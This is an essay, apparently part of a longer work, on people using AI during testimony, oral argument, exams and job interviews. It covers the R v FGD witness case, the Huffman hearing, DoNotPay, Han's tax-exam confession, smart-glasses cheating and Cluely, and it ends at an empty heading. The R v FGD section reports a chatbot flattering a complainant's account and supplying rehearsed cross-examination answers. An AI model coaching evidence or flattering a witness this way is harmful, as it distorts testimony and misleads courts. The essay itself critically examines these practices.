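*R v FGD* concerned help that came before the testimony. The complainant in a rape trial, whom the court called C, was the only prosecution witness. After a day of cross-examination about where C had been that evening, C brought in screenshots to support the account. The defence asked to see everything on C's phone, and the download revealed two documents containing a summary of C's memories of the night, followed by 24 likely cross-examination questions with suggested answers. C explained, "I had put stuff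 into AI to help me prepare myself for the court".

The trial judge decided that this was coaching, whether by AI or by a person, and that a fair trial was now impossible. He ordered a stay, which would have ended the prosecution. The defence had argued that cross-examination could not separate C's own evidence from somebody else's.

In June 2026, the Court of Appeal reversed the stay and ordered a retrial. Its judges agreed that C's preparation was coaching, which they said is forbidden "by any means", and they relied on the dangers described in *Momodou*. The prosecution did not argue otherwise, so the court did not have to consider a serious argument for treating a chatbot differently. That argument would have been difficult to make, because the documents show that the chatbot offered to show C "how strong and consistent your account actually is" before going through the suggested answers.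 An honest witness who reads this may come to court more certain without having remembered anything new.

The judges nevertheless thought a jury could deal with the problem. C had given a recorded interview to the police, apparently years before using the chatbot, and that interview was C's main evidence. Only the answers in cross-examination were in doubt, and jurors could compare those with the documents. Human coaching usually happens in private, but the chatbot's advice was on record in full. The trial judge could also have allowed the defence more time, let it question C about the documents, or given the jury a strong warning.

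Lady Justice May, who gave the judgment, ended by warning that everyone involved should firmly discourage witnesses from using AI to prepare their evidence. This goes further than the line in *Momodou*, because it also covers asking a chatbot who sits where in a courtroom. But a chat about procedure can easily move on to what the witness should say, and a frightened witness may not notice. The judge also pointed out that complainants in sexual cases who use AI may expose more of their private lives to investigation.

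The reasoning about memory applies less well to expert witnesses, because they are in court to give opinions. In September 2026, CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial* covered a lawsuit in which an expert had used ChatGPT to help create his report. An expert who has done this can still show independent judgement by defending the analysis without the model.

### Is live help worse in kind?

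One view is that live help is only a more efficient form of coaching. In both cases the evidence may no longer be the witness's own, which was the objection in *Momodou*. A witness who has learned 24 answers by heart and faces exactly those 24 questions will say much the same as one who reads the answers from a pair of glasses. On this view, the only difference is that the glasses also help with questions the witness hasn't prepared for.

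Cross-examination tests a witness mostly through questions that no coach thought of. A rehearsed witness has to answer these from memory, even if rehearsal has distorted it. A witness with live help never has to, so the questions no longer test the witness at all. This difference in kind helps explain why American courts tolerate a good deal of rehearsal but punish a lawyer for texting "Just say 08/23".

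Live help does not necessarily do more harm than rehearsal. When Jakstys took off his glasses, the help stopped, and Agnello could watch him answer on his own for the rest of that day and all of the next. Nobody can remove a suggested answer from a witness's memory in the same way. After enough rehearsal, the witness may sincerely remember the suggested version and repeat it under further questioning. In *FGD*, the court could avoid this problem because the police had recorded C's account long before the chatbot was involved, but many witnesses have no such recording.

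Whether the court can see the help matters more than how the witness receives it. A witness who needs to check a date may be allowed to look it up in a diary, as long as the lawyers on both sides can read the same page. If the witness secretly heard the same date from the same diary through an earpiece, the answer would be identical, but the cross-examiner would have no reason to ask who wrote the entry, or when.

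A live model could leave better evidence than a human coach. The call log in *Oneta* showed when Jakstys rang "abra kadabra", but not what the voice told him. A chatbot's log can contain every question and every suggested answer, and a judge could compare these with the testimony line by line, as the judge in *NuVasive* did with the text messages. But somebody would have to suspect the witness and obtain the log before the witness deletes it.

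## Lawyers who read out a model's arguments

Unlike a witness, a lawyer arguing a case may rely on other people's work. The injured cyclist's lawyer never saw the van, and may come to court with a colleague's research, an expert's report and an opening speech that a junior drafted. The lawyer has to add professional judgement, deciding which points to make, how far to push them, and what to give up when the judge is plainly unconvinced. The lawyer owes this judgement to the client, and owes the court an honest account of the facts and the law.

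The client is the principal, in both Goffman's sense and the legal one. If the judge asks whether the client, a cyclist, accepts that his lights were off, and the lawyer says yes, the client will usually be bound by that answer. A lawyer who relays a model's output therefore commits the client to it, and the client may not know where the words came from.

### The hearing in *Huffman*

Darren Huffman sued his former employer, United States Steel, for disability discrimination and retaliation. On 12 November 2026 his lawyer, Tom Applewhite, appeared before Judge Nancy Rosenstengel at the federal court in East St. Louis, Illinois. Wilkins quotes at length from Rosenstengel's order of 30 November. When Rosenstengel asked Applewhite a question, he asked for a moment, explaining that he was "just writing notes" into a "system" that pulled up his record. She agreed because she wanted an accurate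 answer. A few seconds later he replied, largely reading from the device in front of him.

He did the same with the questions that followed, typing on his phone, waiting, and reading out the reply. Some of the waits lasted 20 to 30 seconds, according to *Federal Judge Bans Lawyers From Using AI to Answer Questions in Court* (Agraz, 2026). When Rosenstengel asked whether he was using AI, he readily said yes. She told him to argue the case himself, but by her account he kept reading out replies from his phone.

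The judge could not tell from the words "notes" and "system" that a model was composing the lawyer's answers, so the relaying was covert at first. After he admitted it, the relaying was open, but she still objected, mainly because she saw no sign that he was assessing whether the model's answers were accurate or whether the arguments served his client. Davis (2026), in *Federal judge says no to lawyers using chatbots in courtroom*, quotes her as saying that he had "offloaded core legal tasks to AI" and was "almost entirely dependent" on it to address the court.

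The timing supports the judge, although she cannot see what a lawyer is thinking, and someone who has worked on a case for months may recognise a good answer at a glance. Palin and colleagues measured 37,000 people typing on phones in 2019 and found an average speed of 36 words a minute. At that speed, a twelve-word prompt takes 20 seconds. Even the longest waits would have left about ten seconds for the model to reply and for Applewhite to read its answer.

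Rosenstengel imposed no penalty. Raw Story's *'Almost entirely dependent'* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report, notes that she called Applewhite capable and did not say any of his answers were wrong. He had ignored her instruction, but her written guidelines did not yet forbid what he was doing. She has since added a rule that she "previously thought went without saying". It forbids lawyers and people representing themselves from using AI "when presenting an argument before the Court or during trial", but they may still use it to prepare documents. Huffman lost the case without a trial, for reasons Rosenstengel said were unrelated to AI.

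Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, the usual rule against careless legal work, would have been awkward to apply. It requires lawyers to make a reasonable inquiry into the facts and law behind their written submissions, and courts can punish those who don't. The committee that revised the rule in 1993 explained that it does not cover matters that first come up in oral argument, where lawyers may say things they would not have said with more time to reflect. That allowance makes sense for lawyers who are thinking aloud, but a lawyer reading from a phone is delivering something closer to a written brief, without the duty to check it first. Lawyers also have a duty of candour, but it forbids only statements they know to be false.

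Other judges have punished lawyers who left their work to AI despite having plenty of time to check it. In April 2026, a federal magistrate judge in *White v. Walmart* sanctioned a lawyer for relying entirely on AI to find gaps in the other side's responses to requests for evidence, according to *Indiana Judge Rules AI Cannot Substitute for Attorney Review in Discovery*.

### The lawyer's side

Applewhite did not think he had done anything wrong. According to IT之家's *美国一律师打官司照着AI回答内容辩护，气得法官修改法庭准则* (2026), a Chinese news report, he told the judge that he had worked very carefully the night before to make sure that his system, which uses AI to pull data from his records, was accurate. He regarded this as part of his preparation and had come to court ready to address her this way. Raw Story reports that he also said he would be very limited without the system.

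He later told Reuters that he had used AI responsibly. The system worked offline and drew on ten years of his own case records. He said it made him a better lawyer, and that AI could help employees take on companies with far more resources.

Parts of this are persuasive. Keeping the system offline protects his clients' confidential papers from exposure, one of the risks that Rosenstengel's new guidelines warn about. A model that draws on the case file is also less likely to invent facts than one that answers without it. And a lawyer who has prepared to argue with a tool can't easily stop using it halfway through the hearing. Stopping might have left Huffman with a worse advocate that day, although Applewhite could have asked for a break or offered to answer the harder questions in writing.

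Checking the system is different from checking its answers. If Applewhite tested it the night before by asking it to find a supervisor's email in the file, and it succeeded every time, he had good reason to trust it with similar requests. But he could not have checked in advance an argument it would compose in reply to the judge's question.

### If every answer had been right

Nobody has shown that Applewhite's answers were bad, and a model can be good at this kind of work. In July 2025 Adam Unikowsky, a lawyer who regularly argues before the US Supreme Court, gave the model Claude Opus 4 the briefs and main precedents from *Williams v. Reed*, a civil rights case he had argued there. He then had it answer the questions the justices had asked at the argument, in a copy of his voice. Law360's *Top Supreme Court Atty Touts AI Version Of Own Argument* (2025) quotes him as saying that many of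 the answers were "as good or better than mine".

*An AI Playground for the Courts* (Ho and Martin, 2026) agrees that many of the answers sounded plausible, but notes that Claude sometimes missed the point of a question and that the audio needed a lot of editing. The justices had also put their questions to Unikowsky, so they could not follow up on anything Claude said. In *AI in the Courtroom*, the law professor James Grimmelmann warns that a convincing answer can rest on faulty reasoning, and that a judge who doesn't specialise in the area may not notice. But models have improved a great deal since Opus 4, so the next question is which of Rosenstengel's reasons would still apply if the answers were always right.

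Her complaint about checking would be much weaker if the source were perfect, because people check answers to catch mistakes and a lawyer would have little to catch. Applewhite would still have been careless if he couldn't have known that his source was perfect, but his carelessness would have done no harm.

Her complaint about the client's interests would still hold, because a true answer can lose a case. Suppose a warehouse worker with a bad back is suing for disability discrimination, and the judge asks, "If the company offered her a desk job, does her claim fail?" A model might correctly reply that most such claims do. Her lawyer knows from talking to her that the desk job was on the night shift and that she has a small child, and would say that it depends on the job. A model with the whole file might give that answer too. But some answers give up part of the claim to save the rest, and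 the client is entitled to have that choice made by someone she hired and can dismiss.

Rosenstengel also said that relying on AI undermines the live exchange central to oral argument. That objection is less convincing if the answers are right. Lawyers, unlike witnesses, are questioned mainly to find out whether an argument works. If the model's reply is sound, the judge has learned what she needed to know. The real problem for her is that she can no longer tell which concessions the lawyer has thought about.

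She added that no chatbot holds a law licence. Judge Brantley Starr of Texas had made a similar point in a 2023 order on AI in court filings. Fortune (2023) quotes his argument that lawyers swear an oath to uphold the law and represent their clients, while an AI system has no allegiance to anyone. Even a perfect model would have no allegiance, but neither does a textbook, and lawyers read aloud from textbooks all the time. The oath binds the lawyer who speaks, and the lawyer keeps it by deciding whether the passage is worth reading out. Starr also listed good uses of AI, including working out what the judge might ask at oral argument.

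A lawyer's licence and oath matter because the person who holds them is supposed to exercise judgement. If a lawyer had a perfect model and personally made every choice that could bind the client, a judge would have little reason to object. Stopping Applewhite was justified because his model was imperfect and he had only a few seconds for each answer.

### AI help from the back room

Rosenstengel's rule forbids more than the conduct that led to it. She criticised Applewhite because he was not using AI "merely to expedite his search through the record", which implies that faster searching would have troubled her less. But her rule also bans lawyers in her courtroom from asking a model which page of the testimony contains a date.

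*Closed AI Platform Delivers Fast Answers to Lawyers During Trial* (Zheng and Fraser, 2026) describes a more careful way to use a model during a trial. Zheng works for White & Case, the law firm that used a custom-built platform to represent Toshiba America in a six-week jury trial, and Fraser is Toshiba America's chief legal officer. A lawyer in court who vaguely remembered a helpful exhibit could send an urgent email to the team. A team member would then query the platform, which linked each answer to its source documents, and could find the relevant passage within minutes. Several people reviewed the outputs, and the firm encouraged even its most junior staff to challenge them. The firm never gave witnesses access to the platform.

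This account comes from the firm and the client, who are pleased with the project. They give no error rates and don't mention whether the judge knew. But the arrangement passes the test of independent judgement more easily than Applewhite's did, because someone who knew the case could open the source and reject a bad result before the lawyer in court used it. The process took minutes instead of seconds and required a team, which an employee's lawyer who works alone doesn't have.

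Zheng and Fraser predict that legal teams that reject AI will soon be at a disadvantage. If they are right, a ban that covers only the lawyer at the lectern will favour large firms, where a colleague can consult a model and pass that lawyer a note. Rosenstengel's words "during trial" may cover the colleague too, but she would have trouble finding out whether the colleague had used a model.

No American court or bar association appears to have expressly allowed lawyers to take answers from a model while they argue. Most have no rule on it, and their guidance is largely about documents. EconoTimes' *Illinois Judge Bars Lawyers From Using AI While Presenting Arguments* (2026) reports that the Illinois Supreme Court, whose policy took effect in January 2025, does not require lawyers to disclose their use of AI but expects them to review and verify the output before submitting it. The New York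 State Unified Court System's *Annual Report to the Chief Judge and Chief Administrative Judge* (2025) likewise lists a model rule on using generative AI to prepare material.

The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, from July 2024, is easier to apply to a hearing. It advises that how much checking a lawyer must do depends on the tool and the task, and that lawyers may not rely solely on AI for work that calls for professional judgement. Under that advice, during an argument a lawyer could use a well-tested program to find a page number, but could not let it decide what to concede. This is a better line than Rosenstengel's, but a complete ban is much easier to enforce, because a judge watching a lawyer look at a phone can't tell which of the two the lawyer is doing.

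### DoNotPay and the speeding ticket

DoNotPay, an American company that called itself "the world's first robot lawyer", planned to have a defendant repeat a model's arguments in court almost four years before *Huffman*. The company had started in 2015 with a chatbot for contesting parking tickets. In January 2023 its founder, Joshua Browder, announced that a defendant would fight a speeding ticket in court the following month with the company's help. The defendant would wear smart glasses that picked up the proceedings, listen to the program's replies through a small speaker, and repeat them. DoNotPay kept the defendant's name and the court's location secret. Browder also offered a million dollars to any lawyer with a case before the US Supreme Court who would wear earphones and repeat the program's output word for word.

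Neither experiment took place. Browder called off the traffic case on 25 January, saying that several state bars had threatened the company and that one official had mentioned possible prosecution and six months in jail. State bars oversee lawyers, and states generally make it an offence for anyone else to practise law. Browder is the main public source for these threats. Because he backed down, no court had to decide whether a program that supplies a defendant's lines is practising law. Rosenstengel handled a related case later that year, when a law firm sued DoNotPay for operating without a licence. She dismissed the suit because the firm had not shown that DoNotPay had harmed it.

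The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, challenged the company's advertising instead. It announced a complaint in September 2024 and made its order final in February 2025. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and to warn people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023 about the limits of its legal services. The company may no longer advertise that its service performs like a real lawyer without evidence. According to the FTC, DoNotPay had never tested whether its chatbot's work was as good as a human lawyer's and had not hired lawyers to assess it.

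The FTC was punishing untested claims. It did not rule on whether a defendant may repeat a program's words to a judge, or on whether the program would have given the speeding driver good advice. A company that tested its product properly and advertised it honestly could comply with the order and still face the same threats from state bars.

### People who have no lawyer

Few people hire a lawyer to fight a speeding ticket, and many can't afford one when much more is at stake. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, estimated in 2022 that low-income Americans get no legal help, or not enough, for 92 per cent of their serious civil legal problems. Without a model, a tenant facing eviction would usually have no help in a hearing that may last five minutes, against a landlord's lawyer who handles evictions every week.

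A model can help people like this before a hearing. The American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Help You Win in Court?* discusses a Californian without a lawyer who overturned a $55,000 judgment on appeal using only AI tools. But preparation doesn't cover unexpected questions from the judge. If the landlord's lawyer says that the tenant waived her right to repairs, she may not know what "waived" means or that she has a good reply. A model could explain the word and give her the reply in a few seconds.

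The duty of professional judgement is no reason to refuse the tenant this help, because she has no client and no legal training. Applewhite, by contrast, owed Huffman the judgement of a trained lawyer. Rosenstengel's ban applies to both Applewhite and the tenant, but her main reason for it applies only to Applewhite.

The tenant is also less able than a lawyer to notice a bad answer. If she reads out a damaging admission, she can lose her home, and she has nobody to complain to afterwards. Fluent answers may mislead the judge about how much she understands. Judges often slow down and explain things to people who seem lost, but they may not do so for a tenant who has just given a polished argument about waiver.

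The most serious difficulty is that people without lawyers are often also witnesses. If the tenant says, "I reported the leak in March, so the landlord had time to fix it," the first half is evidence and the second is argument. A model may properly help with the argument but not the evidence, and it will write both. Jones ran into this problem when she opened ChatGPT at her deposition in the Delta case.

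English courts have long let people without a lawyer bring a helper, who doesn't have to be a lawyer and is known as a McKenzie friend after a 1970 divorce case. Guidance that senior judges issued in 2010 allows the friend to take notes, help with papers and quietly give advice during the hearing, but not to speak for the litigant without the judge's permission. English judges accept quiet advice during a hearing as long as they can see who is giving it and can send that person out.

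A judge could let the tenant use a model on similar terms. She would tell the judge she was using it, keep the screen where the other side could see it, and put it away when asked about what she saw or did. She would still get some bad advice, as people do from McKenzie friends. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often the model is wrong in cases like hers, compared with how often tenants lose good cases because they don't know what to say. A court could find out by trying it in small claims, where a mistake wouldn't lead to someone losing their home.

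Anyone asking a court for permission to use AI in oral argument would have to be open about the AI. In 2025 Jerome Dewald, representing himself before a New York appeals court, got permission to play a recorded video of his argument, but the speaker in the video was an AI avatar. According to Fortune (2025), Dewald had hoped the avatar would present his case without his usual mumbling and stumbling. Justice Sallie Manzanet-Daniels had the video shut off and told him, "I don't appreciate being misled." She then let him make the argument himself.

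## Exams and job interviews

Examiners and job interviewers use an answer only as evidence of what the candidate can do, whereas a judge can use a sound argument no matter who composed it. An examiner who asks how to tax the sale of a family farm already knows the answer, and an interviewer who asks a programmer to sort a list of names will delete the code afterwards.

Test designers treat this as a question of validity, the degree to which a score supports the conclusion people draw from it. If a model worked out the answers to a tax exam, a high mark is evidence of the model's ability rather than the candidate's ability to advise on tax.

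Job interviews are weak evidence of how well someone will do the job, even when everyone is honest. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett et al., 2022) found that structured interviews, in which every candidate answers the same questions, predicted job performance better than the other common hiring methods. The correlation was only 0.42, so interview scores account for about 18 per cent of the variation in performance. If every candidate read out answers from similar models, interviews would lose most of that predictive power.

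### Why covert relaying in a test is deception

The case against the relayer can be set out in five steps:

1. Examiners and interviewers treat an answer as evidence of the candidate's own ability, and the candidate knows this.
2. A candidate who covertly relays a model's answer leads them to believe that it came from that ability.
3. It did not, and the candidate knows that too.
4. Knowingly leading someone into a false belief in order to gain by it is deception.
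5. So covert relaying in a test is deception.

A candidate who relays an AI's answer can deceive the examiner or interviewer even if the answer is correct. Similarly, a man who sends his insurer a friend's chest X-ray as his own deceives the insurer, even though the X-ray accurately shows healthy lungs.

The argument depends on what the examiner expects. Some employers invite candidates to use AI, in which case nobody is misled. It is harder to judge a candidate whose interviewer has said nothing about AI and who honestly thinks that glancing at a model is like glancing at notes. That candidate should be willing to mention the model if asked, while someone who pays for software whose window the interviewer cannot see probably is not willing to.

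A nervous candidate may also relay answers they could have given unaided. The examiner then judges the candidate correctly, but only by luck. Similarly, if a good driver sends a twin to take the driving test, the examiner has no grounds for issuing the licence, even though the driver is competent.

### Testing people with their tools

Defenders of relaying usually blame the test. They argue that a tax accountant will have software and an AI model at work, so an exam without these tools measures a skill the job no longer needs. The argument is particularly strong for programmers, because 84 per cent of the developers in Stack Overflow's 2025 survey were using AI tools or planned to, and about half of the professionals used them every day.

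This is a reason to change the test, and some employers have. It does not excuse a candidate who secretly changes it, because the other candidates are still taking the original test and the examiner will compare all the results as if the conditions were the same.

People also need some knowledge of their own to use a tool well. In the Stack Overflow survey, the most common complaint, from 66 per cent of developers, was that AI solutions were almost right. An accountant who cannot tell an almost correct tax return from a correct one adds very little to the software. An exam without tools is one way to test whether someone has this knowledge.

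### Han's confession

South Korea has the clearest case of AI use in an exam. In April 2026, Han Won-seok, 34, answered 159 of 160 questions correctly in the first stage of the national exam for tax accountants. After the second stage, he was the top scorer in the country. *Top tax accountant exam scorer admits to cheating using AI* (Jung, 2026) reports that tax professionals considered his first-stage score "close to impossible". But the agency that runs the exam found no concrete evidence of cheating, and the four proctors who supervised Han said they noticed nothing suspicious.

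On 15 November Han confessed in a video on his lawyer's YouTube channel. He said he had photographed the questions with a miniature camera and taken the answers from a generative AI model, and that he had done the same in the first stage of the certified public accountant exam. He said he had wanted to make his parents proud and was afraid of how long it would take to qualify.

Han had drawn attention to himself by posting his scores in an online forum for tax accountants and crediting self-study. With 130 correct answers and no forum post, he might now be a licensed tax accountant. Prosecutors asked for his arrest on charges of obstructing official duties. According to The Korea Times' *Court rejects arrest warrant for top scorer in tax accountant exam cheating* (2026), a Seoul court refused on 3 December, without deciding the charges, because it saw little risk that he would flee or destroy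 evidence.

### Wearing the glasses and using them

Most of the other cases in 2026 involve smart glasses, some of which can photograph a page and show a model's answer on the lens. *AI glasses solve 4 CSAT math questions in 10 seconds* (Jung, 2026) describes a reporter trying a pair in a Seoul shop and getting correct answers to four mock exam questions within 10 seconds. The glasses sometimes failed to read a question or stopped responding. One company advertises them for rent from 9,900 won (about seven dollars) a day.

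| Exam | What the authorities reported | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| TOEIC English test, South Korea | Two candidates wore smart glasses, on different dates | Under review in June, with a ban of up to five years possible |
| National Taiwan University, entrance exam for medicine and dentistry | A candidate used AI glasses | Zero for the paper and loss of that admission route |
| Taiwan's national subject tests | A candidate had AI glasses in the physics paper | At worst, zero for the subject |
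| South China Agricultural University, final exams | Several students brought in smart glasses and other devices | Discipline under the university's misconduct rules |
| University of Auckland, a test | A student wore smart glasses | A penalty that the university would not disclose |
| University of Seoul, entrance exam | A candidate wore smart glasses | Removal from the room and a three-year ban |

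In most of these cases, the authorities have shown only that a candidate had the glasses. Global Times' *Guangdong university punishes students for using smart glasses to cheat in exams* (2026) reports cheating in its headline, but the university said in its notice only that the students had brought the devices into exam rooms. In Auckland, according to 1News' *Uni student caught wearing smart glasses in exam* (2026), staff had announced beforehand that students could not wear smart glasses. An invigilator took the student's pair away and let the student carry on. The Korea Times' *TOEIC takers caught using AI smart glasses during exams in Korea* (2026) describes both candidates as attempting to cheat, but the organisers had not yet decided whether they had.

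The Taiwanese reports are more definite. *科技始終來自人性？！* (姚, 2026) reported that the university candidate was retaking the entrance exams and used AI glasses in the biology paper, the first such case in Taiwan. A month later, *分科測驗首見「AI眼鏡」作弊！金屬探測器揪出 該科恐0分* (許, 2026) reported that the physics candidate had also used AI glasses.

The biggest crackdown came four days after Han's confession, when more than 500,000 South Koreans sat the College Scholastic Ability Test (CSAT), the national university entrance exam. Supervisors had orders to inspect every pair of glasses. The government also sent three disaster alerts to mobile phones nationwide, which sounded loudly even on muted phones and exposed 54 candidates. The Korea Times' *Over 110 caught with illegal electronic devices during CSAT* (2026) gives a total of 111 cases, or about one candidate in 4,500.

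Only five of the 111 were caught using a device. Jung (2026), in *98 CSAT test-takers caught in cheating crackdown*, reports that one used smart glasses, one used a miniature camera and wireless earphones, one photographed the paper with a phone, and two used phones in the toilets. When the ministry announced the total, it had not said that a model had answered a question for any of them.

English figures have the same limitation. The News International's *Smart glasses could drive next wave of exam cheating, UK watchdog warns* (2026) reports a warning from Sir Ian Bauckham, head of the exam regulator Ofqual, that regulators will need to keep pace with consumer technology such as smart glasses. Phones and other devices accounted for 2,225 cases of student malpractice in the 2025 exams, or 44.3 per cent of the total. But devices have been the most common kind of malpractice since 2018, four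 years before ChatGPT was released, so the figure is a poor guide to how many students use AI.

### Punishing possession

An answer on a lens disappears when the wearer switches the glasses off, so a proctor can rarely prove that anyone read it. Exam authorities have responded by punishing possession. Jung (2026) reports in *AI glasses raise cheating fears ahead of CSAT, putting teachers under pressure* that having smart glasses at the CSAT counts as cheating. The ministry cancels the candidate's results and bars them from the next year's exam. Taiwan's exam centre is planning a similar rule, according to CNA's *大考中心擬加重智慧眼鏡罰則 隨身攜帶該節不計分* (2026). Candidates who wear or carry smart glasses would score zero for that session, whether or not they used them.

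The South Korean government argues that cheating with AI glasses takes fair opportunities away from students who have worked hard (The Korea Times, *Gov't vows zero tolerance against cheating with AI glasses*, 2026). That is a good reason for a strict rule, as long as candidates hear about it in time. But the checks also affect honest candidates. Park (2026), in *Students take Korea's biggest college exam amid AI cheating fears*, describes a school leaver who was worried about his horn-rimmed glasses, and students and parents who were uneasy about last-minute changes to the rules. Some people have prescription lenses in their smart glasses, so Auckland's invigilators tape over the camera and let the student keep the glasses on.

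Possession of a banned device is enough to justify cancelling an exam paper, because the examiner can no longer trust the result, but it is weaker evidence of dishonesty. The South Korean government wants to bar people who cheat with AI from the CSAT for up to 10 years. A penalty that heavy should require proof that the candidate used AI.

### Interview Coder and Cluely

An employer who interviews by video can't inspect the candidate's glasses or search the room, and the candidate controls the computer. In early 2025 Roy Lee and Neel Shanmugam, two Columbia University students, took advantage of this with Interview Coder, a program designed for technical interviews, in which programmers solve puzzles while sharing their screens. It showed the candidate a model's solution in a window the interviewer couldn't see. Lee posted a video of himself using it in an interview for an Amazon internship,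 which he said he was offered.

Columbia began disciplinary proceedings against both founders and suspended Lee for a year. Lee said the suspension was for publishing material from his disciplinary hearing. Both men left the university. In April 2025 they announced $5.3 million in funding for a new company, Cluely, which extended the idea to exams, sales calls and other conversations under the slogan "cheat on everything". In the launch video, Lee wears the technology on a date and unsuccessfully uses it to lie about his age and his knowledge of art.

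TechCrunch reported later that month that Cluely had removed references to exams and job interviews from its website. Lee told TechCrunch that the invisible window was an add-on, and that most business customers turned it off because of the legal implications. By the end of 2025, Cluely was selling its product mainly as a meeting assistant that takes notes and suggests replies, though it still advertised that other people on the call could not detect it. The product could still suggest replies in a job interview, so the change in marketing did little to prevent the original use.

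Lee, one of the founders, said in defence that programmers now work with AI, so it makes no sense to interview them as if they didn't. He also had a low opinion of the interview puzzles, which he had spent hundreds of hours practising, and many programmers agree that they have little to do with the job. Cluely argued more broadly in its manifesto that people had also called calculators, spellcheckers and Google cheating before they got used to them, and it told readers to start cheating because "when everyone does, no one is".

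The complaint about puzzles is fair, but Lee could have raised it with Amazon without deceiving the interviewer. The comparison with calculators leaves out how schools came to accept them. Pupils used them in plain view of teachers, and exam boards decided which papers to allow them in, so nobody had to pass off a calculator's arithmetic as their own.

The manifesto is right that if everyone relayed AI answers and everyone knew it, no interviewer would be deceived. But interviewers would then learn almost nothing from the answers and would stop asking the questions. Until then, Cluely's customers gain an advantage only because most of their competitors answer for themselves.

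### Bans, in-person rounds and open use of AI

Amazon told reporters in 2025 that candidates must acknowledge that they won't use unauthorised tools in an interview. Anthropic, which makes the model Claude, published guidance that July allowing applicants to use Claude to prepare and to polish their applications, but not in live interviews unless the company says otherwise. Rules like these make the interviewer's expectations clear, but they don't stop a candidate who is prepared to lie, and detection is difficult.

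In a podcast interview in June 2025, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the company would introduce at least one in-person interview round to make sure that candidates knew the fundamentals. Meeting in person makes a hidden window of AI answers useless, but it costs money and is harder on candidates who live far away, care for someone or find travel difficult.

Other companies allow the tools. Canva, an Australian design software company, announced in June 2025 that it expected candidates for many engineering jobs to use AI in their technical interviews. Its engineers had found that models could easily solve the problems in its old computer science interview, so they replaced these with larger, vaguer tasks that a single prompt could not complete. Interviewers watch how candidates break the task down and handle the model's mistakes, which in effect tests their independent judgement.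 Canva reported that candidates with little AI experience often struggled because they could not guide the model or tell when its suggestions were poor. Meta said in July 2025 that it was also trying out interviews in which candidates could use AI, and noted in an internal message that this would make cheating with a model less effective.

A test that allows AI works only while the person adds something to the tool's output. *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* (Hume, 2026) describes a take-home programming test at Anthropic in which applicants could use AI. Claude Opus 4 did better than most applicants within the time limit, and the later Claude Opus 4.5 matched the best ones. The company could then no longer tell whether a strong result came from the applicant, and had to design a more unusual problem. Models have improved since, so employers that allow AI will have to keep redesigning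 their tests.

An employer can combine the two approaches by spending an hour with the candidate in person without a model, to see what they know, and another hour with one, to see whether they can use it. Universities could do much the same. Times Higher Education's *‘Checkmate’ looms for traditional tests amid AI glasses epidemic* (2026) quotes an assessment expert who thinks banning the technology will not solve the problem.

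### Candidates who need live assistance

A ban on all live assistance would exclude some disabled people. A deaf candidate may need software that captions the interviewer's questions, and a candidate who cannot speak may need a synthetic voice. Both may be reading from a screen while the interviewer waits.

The law already has a way to distinguish this from cheating. Under the Americans with Disabilities Act, an employer's tests must reflect the skills they are meant to measure, not the candidate's impairment, unless the impaired skill is the one being tested. Exam boards in England similarly let a person read the questions aloud to a candidate who has difficulty reading, but not in a paper that tests reading.

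The difference between an accommodation and relaying is whether the help supplies the ability being tested. Captions deliver the question and a synthetic voice delivers the answer, but the candidate still composes the answer. A model that receives the question and writes the answer does the candidate's part, even if the candidate's anxiety is a disability and they can't answer well without the model. That candidate may need more time, written questions or a different kind of test.

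Employers sometimes have to adjust a test for a disabled applicant. Terri Brookes, a law graduate with Asperger's syndrome, applied to become a trainee at the British government's legal service in 2015. The first stage was a multiple-choice test of judgement in work situations. She asked to give her own answers in short written form instead, which she could manage. The service refused, and she missed the pass mark by two points. In *Government Legal Service v Brookes* (2017), the Employment Appeal Tribunal upheld a ruling that the service had discriminated against her.

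Language models make some accommodations harder to classify. *Using large language models to accelerate communication for eye gaze typing users with ALS* (Cai et al., 2024) tested a system for people who are paralysed and type by looking at letters. The user enters little more than the first letter of each word, and a model proposes whole sentences. A candidate might enter "wcsbiil" and choose "We chose steel because it is lighter". The model has written out most of the letters, but the candidate had the sentence in mind and would reject a wrong one, so this use easily passes the test of independent judgement.

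Software that reminds a candidate with attention difficulties to answer the second half of a question is harder to judge. It would be a reasonable accommodation for someone applying to be a programmer, but perhaps not for a live radio presenter, whose job includes keeping track of a conversation.

Candidates usually arrange accommodations in advance, so the examiner or employer knows about them. But some people keep a disability secret because they expect employers to reject them for it. A deaf candidate who quietly turns on captions is hiding them from the interviewer, but is not misleading anyone about their ability to do the job. Employers could make this secrecy unnecessary by offering captions and written questions to everyone.

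### Who pays when relaying works

A candidate who passes by relaying AI answers gets the job or the licence but risks exposure. The employer may pay for months of poor work and then have to hire again. If the job allows AI, though, the new employee may do it well with the same model, and the employer may lose little.

Clients of a licensed professional are in a worse position. People who hire a tax accountant usually can't judge the advice themselves, which is why the state sets an exam. If Han had qualified, his clients would have had no way of knowing that a model had passed the exam. If he had then missed an error in a client's tax return, the client could have owed the extra tax and perhaps a penalty.

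Honest competitors lose even if the relayer is good at the job. In Korean and mathematics, the CSAT gives its top grade to roughly the best 4 per cent of candidates, so a relayer who gets into that group can push someone else out. The person who just missed the grade will probably never find out why, and so cannot complain. The education ministry promised to decide this year's cases, including appeals, before it releases scores on 11 December, so that they would not affect other candidates' results. An employer can dismiss a relayer months later, but the runner-up will usually have taken another job by then.

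### Selling a tool for covert use

The candidate decides to relay the AI's answers and is the first person to blame, but a company that sells the tool knowing what customers want it for shares the blame. One way to judge a product is to ask whether people would still buy it if the other person could see it. They would still buy captioning software, but hardly anyone would pay for a version of Interview Coder that notified the interviewer it was running.

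A hidden window has honest uses, such as keeping a presenter's private notes off a shared screen, so a company is not responsible for cheating just because it offers one. Advertising the window for job interviews is much stronger evidence of responsibility, and Cluely's original slogan made an innocent explanation unlikely. Removing the slogan reduces the company's responsibility only if it also tries to prevent the use it once promoted, for example by making the window visible during interviews.

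Makers of smart glasses have a better defence, because most of what the glasses do has nothing to do with exams, but they could still make covert use harder. *South Korea checks every pair of glasses after AI cheating scandal* (Stan, 2026) reports that South Korean officials are debating whether to require manufacturers to make such devices flash or beep while in use. A light would help a proctor in a crowded exam hall, though it would not have exposed Han, who did not use smart glasses.

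## Sales and customer service calls

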